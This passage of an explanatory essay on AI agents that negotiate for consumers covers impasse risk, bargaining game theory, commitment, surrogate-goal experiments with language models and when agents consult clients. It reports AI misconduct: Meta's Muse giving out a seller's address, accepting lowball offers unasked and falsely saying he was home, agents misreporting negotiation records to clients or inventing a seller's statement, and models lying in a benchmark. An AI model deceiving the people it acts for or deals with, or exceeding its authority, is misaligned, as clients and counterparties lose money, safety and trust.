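| Net saving | $655,000 | $910,000 |

The company does better with the tougher request even though most suppliers turn it down. If the suppliers decide independently, the net saving will rarely differ from $910,000 by more than about $80,000, so even a very cautious finance director has little reason to prefer the softer request. A household making one purchase has no other deals to make up for a failed one.

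The company can also learn from early replies. It might try both discounts on the first hundred suppliers and use whichever works better for the remaining 900. If more than a third of those who refuse are leaving, it should switch to 2%, because the cost of replacing them then exceeds the extra savings. By contrast, a family selling its house may learn that it asked too much only by losing its one serious buyer.

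These advantages don't apply to every contract. A factory may depend on a single firm for a part it needs to keep production running, and losing that firm could cost far more than $3,000. Its AI should treat that negotiation more like the purchase of a family home than one contract among a thousand. A rise in the price of steel could also lead hundreds of suppliers to refuse a discount in the same week.

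Like a household, a supplier often can't spread the risk of an impasse. A small manufacturer that sells most of its output to one retailer may accept a bad price because it fears losing that customer. Bargaining theory predicts this, because the side with more to lose from an impasse tends to concede first. Some of what a large buyer saves by automating its negotiations may therefore come from its suppliers' fear of impasse rather than from how well the software negotiates.

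### Which consumer agents haggle?

In September 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, launched Muse, a general-purpose agent for ordinary consumers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that the agent can negotiate on a person's behalf, and mentions selling a car for more and lowering a bill. CarEdge's specialised car-buying agent also negotiates.

OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, can search and pay. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, November 13, 2026) explains that many people already use ChatGPT to research products and compare options, and that the wallet lets dots complete the purchase. The wallet adds a way to pay but no ability to bargain, though a dot could perhaps ask a seller for a discount if its user told it to. At launch, the wallet was available only to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro.

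Both companies require the user's approval before any money leaves the user's account. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint or face scan. Steele adds that OpenAI aims to give the agents more control eventually. Muse also asks before buying, and Link, one of the payment services it uses, offers a return guarantee on eligible items.

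These safeguards, like the consent rule that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, apply only to purchases, so they don't protect a buyer from losing a deal. For example, a return guarantee doesn't help a buyer whose agent refuses an offer on a car that the dealer then sells to somebody else.

### The keyboard sale

A check on purchases also does little for a seller. In late September, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address for the pickup. When the buyer wrote that he had arrived, Muse replied that Robb was there, although Robb was out and knew nothing about any of it.

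The buyer, who had brought his wife and daughter, waited for 20 minutes and gave up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a blog post that summarises reporting by the Guardian. An hour later, Robb's account sent him an apology claiming that Robb had got tied up. Robb also told the Guardian that Muse had accepted lowball offers without asking him.

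If his account is right, Muse was too accommodating on price and then lost the sale anyway. An agreement rate would count this as a success because the two sides agreed. A fairer measure would count only the deals that the parties carried out.

It is less clear that Muse exceeded its authority. While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have acted on permission it already had. EconoTimes later reported in *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) that, according to Robb, a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup, although he had expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Because an agent can accept an offer by answering a message, permission to reply can amount to permission to sell, even if the seller thinks of replying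 as a minor chore.

This was one sale by a reviewer who was testing the agent, so it doesn't show how often such things happen among Muse's millions of users. Robb and the buyer later made amends.

### Savings, reservations and bans

The evidence that these agents save people money is just as thin, since it consists of individual anecdotes. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, encouraged users to see whether Muse could find them $1,000 in savings. Eric Hal Schwartz tried it for TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* and saved $35. Other users reported finding cheaper insurance, forgotten subscriptions and unused gift cards, but many of the early examples came from Meta's own employees.

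Most of these savings don't come from bargaining. Cancelling a forgotten subscription carries no risk of impasse, because there is no deal that the user wants to keep. Asking an internet provider for a lower bill carries only a small risk if the provider will continue the service at the old price. A careful agent should probably look for savings like these before it haggles over anything the user could lose.

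An agent can also reduce the risk of losing an item by reserving it, without offering more for it. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a test in which the technology site The Verge had Muse, Meta's agent, reserve ten luxury products on The RealReal, a resale site. Each reservation lasted 20 minutes, but Muse kept renewing them for hours and bought nothing. The products were one of a kind, so nobody else could buy them while Muse held them.

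For the buyer, this is close to ideal, like having a dealer hold a used car for free while her AI looks for a better price elsewhere. She can hold out without risking losing the car. But it hurts the seller and the other shoppers. If many agents did this, sites would probably limit renewals or charge a deposit, which would also hurt buyers who only wanted 20 minutes to think.

Some businesses already refuse to deal with agents. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and Steele reports that some retailers also ban them. A user can therefore lose a deal before her agent has made an offer. A Resy user could also lose her account and the bookings she would have made herself.

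## What happens when both sides' agents refuse to give way?

The calculation of the best final offer treated the seller's minimum as a fixed number the AI had to guess. But sellers can use AI negotiators too, and in 2026 CDG News reported the first publicly known car deal between two of them. When both sides decide in advance how hard their agents will push, each side's best choice depends on what the other chooses.

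### A game over $100

Suppose a deal would produce a surplus of $100, and each principal must choose beforehand between a moderate agent and a firm one. Two moderate agents split the $100 equally. A firm agent insists on $70, and a moderate agent facing it accepts the remaining $30. Two firm agents never agree, so neither principal gets anything.

| | Against a moderate agent | Against a firm agent |
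|---|---|---|
| A moderate agent earns | $50 | $30 |
| A firm agent earns | $70 | $0 |

If all the other agents are moderate, a principal who switches to a firm one gains $20. If all the others are firm, she should choose a moderate one, because she then gets $30 instead of nothing. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

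If the other side's agent is firm with probability p, a moderate agent earns 30p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 20p, on average, and a firm one earns 70(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4, so if each side is firm 40% of the time, neither can do better by changing. This is the only equilibrium in which both sides behave alike. Two firm agents meet in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of negotiations, and those talks fail. Each principal earns $42 on average, $8 less than if every agent were moderate.

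No principal has a reason to fix this alone. If a principal replaces her firm agent with a moderate one, her own average stays at $42, while the other side's average rises by $40. The other side gains $20 when its agent is moderate and $70 when its agent is firm.

The losses grow quickly if firm agents demand more:

| Firm agent's demand | Share of agents that are firm | Talks that fail | Average gain per principal |
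|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 4% | $48 |
| $70 | 40% | 16% | $42 |
| $80 | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| $90 | 80% | 64% | $18 |

A larger reward for firmness leads more principals to choose it, until failed deals cancel out the advantage. Risk aversion leads fewer to choose it. If every principal had the square-root utility of the risk-averse car buyer, and firm agents demanded $70, about 19% of agents would be firm. Fewer than 4% of talks would fail, and each principal would earn about $48 on average. Risk aversion usually costs a bargainer money when only one side has it, but when both sides have it here, more deals go through.

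### Tying the negotiator's hands

The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one side always has a firm agent and the other always has a moderate one. A principal can hope to be on the winning side if she convinces the other principal that her agent cannot give way.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* how a buyer can improve his position by giving up some of his freedom. A man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays any more. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

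An agent can serve the same purpose. Suppose a company's directors authorise their buyer to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A seller who knows this has the same choice as before. Economists have since developed the idea into a theory of strategic delegation, in which a principal picks an agent whose instructions or incentives differ from her own to change how the other side behaves.

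The tactic can backfire. Schelling points out that an angry seller might keep the house out of spite, or might pay the other party to the bet to cancel it. Worse, the seller may have already bound himself to $19,000. If the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes a similar case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something and find out too late that the other has done the same.

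Commitments can be less rigid. In Dutta's model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers can concede but incur a penalty for doing so, and those who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

### Will the other side believe it?

A car buyer can set a hard spending limit for her AI in seconds, but the dealer sees only a message that the limit exists. She can also raise it from her phone, whereas the directors in Schelling's example can't meet to change theirs. To make the limit a real commitment, the AI's provider would have to let the dealer check it and stop the buyer from changing it during the talks. She then couldn't raise it to rescue a deal she wanted.

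Experiments suggest that using an agent whose incentives are hidden can be worse than using none. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the same kind of proposer-responder game as Choy and colleagues. Responders who sent a delegate did better if the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. If the proposer couldn't, they did worse than without a delegate, because proposers expected delegates to accept tough offers. A dealer who has heard that AI buyers give in easily might likewise make tough offers to an AI whose limit is secret.

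Visible commitments can also support restraint. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that if both sides know each other's contracts with their agents, those contracts can produce any outcome in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the $100 game, that includes the even split. Clients may achieve something similar by hiring lawyers with a reputation for cooperation. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997) tested this in the laboratory and found that people could sustain more cooperation by choosing cooperative agents than by acting on their own.

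People also use commitments less aggressively than theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners of competing firms rarely chose to pay their managers a bonus for sales, although theory predicts they will do so to make their firms compete harder.

In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), 288 students bargained over €12. After an impasse, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject anything below an amount she chose. A purely selfish responder should demand €10, since the proposer would get only €2 without a deal. No responder demanded that much, and most chose an amount close to €6. When both sides could bind themselves at the same time, responders kept even closer to an equal split. In the later rounds, players lost almost no money to failed deals in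 either version, although many deals still failed when neither side could bind itself.

This is encouraging, but it may depend on both players seeing the €12 and sharing a sense of what a fair split is. The students also learned over 16 rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen describe another experiment, by Chen and colleagues, in which proposers conceded more to credible commitments. But responders who learned that the proposer had made a commitment didn't adjust their own, so two firm agents can end up facing each other.

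### Does loyalty require a firm agent?

A loyal agent doesn't have to count the $40 that its firmness costs the other side. A buyer's AI can therefore commit to not giving way and still be loyal, as long as the buyer wants it to and understands that she might lose a deal she would have accepted.

But loyalty seldom requires this. In the $100 game, a firm agent earns more on average only if the other side is moderate more than 60% of the time. At exactly 60%, both kinds of agent average $42, but the firm one leaves its client with nothing in 40% of negotiations, while the moderate one always earns at least $30. A loyal agent for a risk-averse client should therefore be moderate. An AI that can't raise its offer would serve the woman who needs a car by Monday even worse.

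A provider would be disloyal to the buyer if it locked the AI's limit without her agreement, because the AI could not obey her when she changed her mind. Schelling notes that a party with many other negotiations can make its firmness credible by pointing out that a concession would weaken its position in the others. A provider with many clients could do this easily, but it would be sacrificing one client's deal for its own reputation, which the draft insurance rules forbid insurers to do.

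### When one developer serves both sides

A developer whose agents represent both buyers and sellers has a further reason for restraint. When a firm agent wins an extra $20 from a moderate one, another of the developer's clients loses $20. If a share p of its agents is firm, the average client earns 50 × (1 − p²), because two firm agents meet in p² of negotiations and lose the whole $100. The average is highest when no agent is firm.

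Here a client who could face any of the developer's other agents gets a certain $50 if all of them are moderate, compared with a risky average of $42. The developer and the client therefore have the same reason to prefer a common rule. In the moral proxy problem, by contrast, a harder policy raised the clients' total gain but exposed each client to a risk she might not want.

The rule would be harder to apply to other developers' agents. If they learned that this developer's agents always gave way, they would insist on $70 every time. This developer's agents should therefore promise moderation only to agents that follow the same rule, and would need a way to recognise those agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that agents usually have only partial access to one another, and may know little more than that they share a model family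 or a company. That isn't enough to show that they follow the same rule, because agents that share a model can have very different instructions, as they did in the MIT competition.

A developer whose agents represent both sides also has a conflict of interest. It could close more deals by passing each client's confidential limit to the other's agent, but it would then be deciding how much each client gained. A rule of restraint shouldn't depend on sharing those limits.

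It also isn't always obvious what a moderate demand is. Both sides of a real sale may sincerely believe they deserve more than half, and neither knows the size of the surplus. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can block even a fair agreement. Two players of Chicken might toss a coin to decide who gives way, but if each already expects the other to give way, both will refuse the toss. Each also has an incentive to feign this confidence.

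### Making a failed negotiation less costly

A safe Pareto improvement avoids the argument over who should concede. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however they would have bargained without it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that want the same desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send soldiers to claim it, and if both do, there is a war. Suppose the countries instead tell their commissions to send no soldiers, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choices with the same apparent rewards, so they should make the same demands as before, but the result is now harmless if both insist. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, since otherwise the other country's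 army could march in unopposed.

The same approach could work in the $100 game. Suppose the two principals agree that if both agents refuse to give way, an arbitrator will impose a deal for a $40 fee, leaving each side with $30. If the agents continue to bargain as though an impasse would leave both sides with nothing, each still holds firm 40% of the time. In the 16% of talks that used to fail, each side now gets $30, and the average gain rises from $42 to $46.80.

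But suppose the agents take the $30 into account. A firm agent then earns $70 against a moderate one and $30 against a firm one, so it never does worse than a moderate agent. Everyone would choose to be firm, and each side would get $30, $12 less than without an arbitrator. The principals could cause the same problem by choosing firmer agents once they know about the arbitrator. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects each side to join only if joining doesn't lead the other to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops a related approach, in which programs that make incompatible demands renegotiate to an outcome that is better for both.

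Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to involve an outside investor. In the $100 game, the principals could promise that if both agents refuse to give way, the deal will go ahead and the investor will receive the entire $100. An investor who expected this to happen 16% of the time would pay up to $16 for the promise, or $8 to each side. The agents would still gain nothing extra from a double refusal, so they would have no reason to change their demands, and each principal would average $50. This would be hard to do with a car sale, because part of the buyer's surplus is her pleasure in the car's low mileage, which she can't transfer to an investor.

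### Threatening to burn money

Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells Bob's AI that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

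Bob can give his AI an additional goal, which is to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, a threat that costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to make the AI give in. But if the AI refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. Neither of them has to concede anything in advance.

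If the AI responds identically to both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his AI slightly more willing to resist the original threat, but if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, his AI would then resist that threat more often than he wanted.

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers wanted it to give in to both equally often.

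They tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate requests to the model: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and one to answer the rewritten version. The fourth added fine-tuning for the rewriting step. Separating the steps matters because a model that knows the threat to burn money is harmless might refuse to give in for that reason, which would remove Alice's incentive to switch to it.

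| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

The last column measures a side effect. Bob doesn't want his AI to spend his money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes, so Oesterheld and colleagues tested the models on 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

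### How far this helps with haggling

These results come from old models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, which was fine-tuned in 2024. With GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models initially refused every threat and others gave in even to pointless ones, so the researchers had to shape the behaviour they were measuring by including advice in the prompts on when to yield.

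The experiments didn't include a real Alice, so they don't show whether anyone would switch to the harmless threat. Alice would switch only if she trusted that Bob's AI cared about that threat as much as he claimed. She couldn't tell from a single refusal, because an AI that gives in to both threats half the time will also refuse often. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are easier to check, such as a promise never to take a certain action, because the other side can see if that promise is broken.

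Most negotiations are also much more complex than a choice between giving in and refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if Bob could answer the negative advertisements with positive ones, it would be unclear how his AI should respond to burned money. An AI that can reply with any price, date or warranty has many more responses to match.

The biggest obstacle to using a surrogate goal here is that ordinary haggling doesn't involve this kind of threat. A dealer who turns down $8,600 because he wants $9,200 simply keeps his car. He isn't planning to spend money to hurt the buyer, so she has no threat to redirect towards a harmless target. A surrogate goal might be more useful against a customer who demands a discount and threatens to pay for a campaign of bad reviews.

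Lawsuits fall in between, because a failed settlement leads to an expensive fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that parties could honour the result of a simulated conflict instead of fighting a real one. In the earlier example, two unbiased lawyers fail to settle one case in nine, and each trial costs $15,000. If a mock trial cost $1,000 and both sides agreed to accept its verdict, they would save $14,000 each time talks failed. But the lawyers would have to keep negotiating as if a real trial awaited them, because if they bargained with the $1,000 in mind, they would fail to settle one case in three.

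## What instructions should an AI negotiator have?

A client can't plan an answer to every offer, but she can instruct her AI to accept a standing offer when that offer is worth more to her than continuing to negotiate, after accounting for the chance that the talks collapse. This is Sebenius's advice to compare each deal with what would follow a "no", and the AI can apply it with a few estimates.

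### Accept or continue?

Suppose the seller offers $9,000 to the buyer with a $10,000 limit. Accepting gains her $1,000. The AI could counter with $8,500 instead, and it estimates how the seller would respond:

| Seller's response to $8,500 | Chance | Buyer's gain | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 60% | $1,500 | $900 |
| Refuses, but $9,000 stays open | 25% | $1,000 | $250 |
| Leaves | 15% | $0 | $0 |

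Countering is worth $1,150 on average, so the AI should counter.

Suppose losing the car would cost the buyer $1,500 that her stated limit leaves out, perhaps because she would have to rent one for a month. The last row then contributes −$225, lowering the value of countering to $925, so the AI should accept. The same is true for any extra cost above $1,000. The buyer typed $10,000, but her real reservation price is $11,500, because she would be better off paying any price below that than losing the car.

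The AI's estimates matter just as much. If the seller's chance of accepting is 50% and his chance of leaving is 25%, countering is worth $1,000, the same as accepting $9,000, so an error of ten percentage points is enough to remove the benefit of countering. Risk aversion can also change the decision. Even under the original estimates, a buyer with square-root utility would value the counter-offer as much as a certain $970, so her AI should accept $9,000 even if she wouldn't face a rental bill.

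If the seller refuses but leaves $9,000 open, the AI can try again, so that outcome may be worth a little more than $1,000. But the risks accumulate, so if each refusal has a 15% chance of ending the talks, three have a 39% chance. A client who would accept one such gamble might not accept all three, so she may want to cap the risk over the whole negotiation, for example at a 20% chance of losing the car.

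### What the AI has to find out

To apply the rule, the AI needs to know six things about its client. Few people could state them all unprompted, but most could answer concrete questions about them.

| What the AI needs | A question it could ask | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option | "If this car sold tonight, what would you do?" | What an impasse leaves her with |
| Limit | "At what price would you rather do that than buy this car?" | The worst price it may accept |
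| Deadline | "When do you need a car?" | How long it can hold out |
| Cost of no deal | "What would it cost you to keep looking?" | How much an impasse hurts |
| Relationship | "Will you deal with this seller again?" | How hard it should push |
| Risk attitude | A choice between two gambles | How much average gain to give up for safety |

The outside option comes first because the limit depends on it. If the AI begins by asking for the client's budget, she will probably give the amount she has or hopes to spend, which isn't her reservation price. Even a client who knows her true limit may understate it to make the AI bargain harder. If she says $8,800 when she would pay $10,000, the AI will refuse an offer of $9,000, and she may miss out on a $1,000 gain.

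The AI can reduce this problem by asking for a target as well as a limit. It then bargains towards the target but refuses a final price only if that price exceeds the limit. It also has to avoid presenting the target to the other side as the limit. In one simulated negotiation in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the client called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but her agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

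It is hard to put a dollar value on a relationship, but a rough figure is better than none. Suppose a tenant would pay $400 to stay on good terms with her landlord, and asking for a lower rent a third time has a 50% chance of damaging that relationship. The request then costs her $200 on average, even if the landlord would never end the lease over it. A buyer who will never see the seller again can set the relationship's value at zero.

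The buyer may find a question about risk easier to answer if it uses numbers of people instead of percentages. The AI could ask her to imagine 100 buyers like herself and choose whether their AIs should accept or counter. If the AIs accept, all 100 buyers get the car for $9,000. If they counter, 60 pay $8,500, 25 pay $9,000 and 15 lose the car. She will probably consider the rental bill when she answers, so an AI that has already subtracted $1,500 for it should not attribute her whole answer to caution, because that would count the same loss twice.

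Her answer may also differ from how she would bargain herself. In the interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, the economist Alex Imas describes a study still under way. He and a colleague measure people's preferences, such as how patient they are, then ask them to set the preferences of an agent that will make the same choices for them. People give the agent the preferences they wish they had instead of their own. Someone who always gives in to salesmen might therefore ask for a tough negotiator. But she might be thinking of the lower price and not the risk of losing the car, so the AI should show her both before it acts on her request.

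Few people will answer six questions to sell a lamp, and in Project Deal, short interviews were enough for most purchases. For a job or a home, even a long interview may leave out too much. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on AI agents in markets, describes a theoretical result by the economist Annie Liang about matching people with each other. If personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person leads to a better match than searching through any number of AI representations, because the errors in those representations compound. A family's feelings about a house may be nearly as complicated, so the family's AI should expect to ask more questions after the first interview.

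### How much do the client's words matter?

Clients who want the same thing can get very different results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents negotiating over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a $4,000 surplus. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on their average surplus across both roles, with an impasse counting as zero.

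According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated for people as when people negotiated for themselves, even though everybody had the same goal. Differences between the prompts, which the researchers measured by converting the text into numbers, explained 63% of the variation. Participants' measured characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17%, although the agents had no access to them. In notes on a talk Imas gave about the experiment, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that everything that depended on who the participant was explained 73%. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added together.

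Imas says in the interview that people bargaining with each other often split the difference, which keeps their results close together. The agents mostly didn't do this unless a prompt told them to. This suggests that clients who fear an impasse could tell their AI to offer to meet halfway if talks stall. But a dealer who expects that offer can open with a higher price to raise the midpoint.

Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an AI to do what one wants "machine fluency". If this skill varies among people as much as their results suggest, clients who write poor instructions will lose money to clients who write good ones. They also warn of "specification hazard", which arises because no set of instructions covers everything and an AI may fill the gaps in ways its client can't predict.

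Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts before writing their own. According to Bronevetsky, the bad ones consisted of strict boundaries such as a maximum price, and the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. A fixed price would have been useless to these participants because their playbook had to work for cars of different values. A buyer who wants one particular car does need a price limit as well as a strategy, but she doesn't have to write the strategy herself.

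That division of labour could remove much of the inequality. Andrey Fradkin, one of Imas's interviewers, objects that in practice a personal assistant will hand the job to a specialist bargaining agent, which will depend much less on how the client phrases things. The client would then supply the facts in the table of questions, and the provider would supply a strategy it had tested. Imas accepts the objection and presents the experiment as proof that the effect exists and that designers should allow for it, but he does not predict that it will persist.

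Changing the AI model made little difference in this experiment, whereas in Project Deal it mattered much more than the instructions did. This may be because Imas and colleagues' participants put more effort into their instructions. They wrote whole strategies and tested them, while Project Deal's participants mostly mentioned a bargaining style in a short interview. A strong model may help most when the client has given it few instructions.

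### When should the AI ask first?

A client can let the AI decide everything, set limits within which it may act alone, or have it check with her before certain steps, which is called escalation. Full delegation is the quickest, but she then depends entirely on what the AI learned at the start. Preset limits can prevent a purchase at $10,400, but they don't settle whether to accept $9,000 or counter.

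People tend to want more control than is good for their results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people in groups of three played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each group played once with access to an adviser that recommended moves, once with a coach that commented on moves the player had drafted, and once with a delegate that made moves the player couldn't veto. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three. Players could also choose to act alone on any turn.

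| Kind of help | People who would choose it next time | Group's share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 107 | 54.3% |
| Coach | 37 | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 47 | 62.1% |
| None | 52 | 53.7% |

The bottom figure in the last column comes from 72 people in Qian and colleagues' earlier experiment. The delegate's result was 8.4 percentage points higher (p = 0.03, or 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help at once). So the evidence that delegation helped is suggestive at best, though the preference for the adviser is clear.

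The delegate probably came out ahead because it proposed larger and more lopsided trades than people usually do, and these often left both sides better off. Even players who didn't use the delegate for their own proposals seemed to benefit from receiving such offers. Advisers could recommend the same trades, but players sent the recommendations unchanged only 71% of the time. A buyer whose AI escalated every counter-offer to her for approval might likewise tone down bids that would have served her well.

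However, the delegate had two advantages that a car buyer's AI lacks. It knew exactly what each chip was worth to its player, and a bad trade cost very little because the average bonus was only $4.50. When a delegate was available, players used it for 49% of their offers but only 26% of their replies to other players' offers. The sensible equivalent in car buying would be to let the AI bid freely but keep the client involved in decisions that close or end the deal.

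Pan and colleagues found larger gains from keeping the client involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including a car sale and a bicycle sale. Some agents had only a written description of their client's preferences. Others could consult a client, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, and needed the client's consent before closing a deal.

| Client's involvement | Change in payout compared with written instructions |
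|---|---|
| Throughout | +13.7% |
| Opening conversation, then "I'll leave it to you" | +7.0% |
| Only "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

These gains can't have come from learning what the client wanted, because agents that couldn't consult her already had her preferences in writing. More likely, the simulated client encouraged the agent to hold firm. Agents that could consult a client made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for those that couldn't, and conceded in smaller steps. A real buyer may not give such good advice. The gain was also only 1.4% in the car sale, and the games had no rival buyers who might take the item while the agent waited for an answer.

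Escalating to the client works only if the AI reports accurately. In 13% of negotiations with a client, the agent told the client something that didn't match the record or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The grader was also an OpenAI model, which may explain part of that gap, but at a rate anywhere near 46%, escalation would do more harm than good. One agent urged its client to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, which he had never said. The AI should send the seller's own words along with its summary.

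Asking the client also takes time. Suppose the AI faces the $9,000 offer and thinks there is a 50% chance that losing the car would cost her the extra $1,500. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is to counter, which is worth $1,037.50 on average. If it asks, it can accept if she would face the extra cost and counter if she wouldn't, which is worth $1,075 on average. Asking therefore gains her $37.50 on average, but she loses far more than that if the car sells while she is in a meeting. The AI should ask only if the chance of losing the car in the meantime is below about 2%.

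The AI could have asked the same question before it contacted the dealer, when waiting for an answer carried no risk. It should therefore ask about her own situation in the opening interview and save interruptions for what she couldn't have known then, such as a rival buyer turning up. Interrupting her is also more worthwhile when the possible loss is large. If there is a 10% chance that losing the deal would cost her an extra $10,000, asking is worth $135, and the AI should ask as long as the chance of losing the car while it waits is below about 6%.

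If the AI asks too many questions, she may also stop reading them. After thirty messages about routine counter-offers, she may approve the thirty-first without reading it, even if it is a warning that the seller is about to leave. The AI should therefore bargain alone as long as a good standing offer is safe, and ask her before it walks away, refuses an offer that is about to expire, or accepts something she can't undo. It doesn't need to ask again before accepting an offer that clearly meets terms she has already approved.

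She also has to say what the AI should do if she doesn't reply, choosing the outcome she would regret less. For the woman who needs a car, the instructions might be: "Aim for $8,500. Accept $8,800 or less without asking. Never pay more than $10,000. Ask me before refusing a last offer within my limit, and if I haven't answered in half an hour, take it." A buyer with a good alternative across town could change the final clause to "let it go".

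### May the AI call an offer final when it isn't?

Suppose the AI bids $8,500, calls it final and plans to pay $9,250 if the seller refuses. A human lawyer could probably do this. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But the official comment says that, by convention, estimates of value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. That convention doesn't cover inventing another seller who has offered the same car for $8,300, because the existence of an offer is a fact that the other side may rely on.

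The exception depends on what listeners understand. A dealer who hears "final offer" ten times a week doesn't take it at face value, so it hardly deceives him. A private seller might take it literally from software, and he would then have a stronger complaint than the dealer.

AI developers' standards are stricter in places. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to help the people it acts for while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It says that in a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Falsely calling an offer final seems hard to reconcile with this, even if a lawyer would be allowed to do it.

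OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company describes as a formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is less clear on the point. By default, it tells the assistant not to mislead the user, but a car dealer is not the user. It also lets users and developers override many of its defaults. When the assistant acts for a user, the spec warns against misunderstanding the task and being "misled by a third party", errors that could easily cost a car buyer money. Written standards also don't guarantee how a model will behave. GPT-5.2 came out after the October 2025 version of the spec and still lied often in *PieArena*.

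Whether a ban on bluffing hurts the client depends on what sellers believe. Suppose again that the seller's minimum is equally likely to be any figure from $7,000 to $10,000, and that he is willing to keep talking after he refuses an offer.

| What the AI does | Talks that fail | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calls $8,500 final and means it | 50% | $750 |
| Bluffs at $8,500, then offers $9,250; sellers believe the bluff | 25% | $938 |
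| Does the same; sellers have learned to wait | 25% | $563 |

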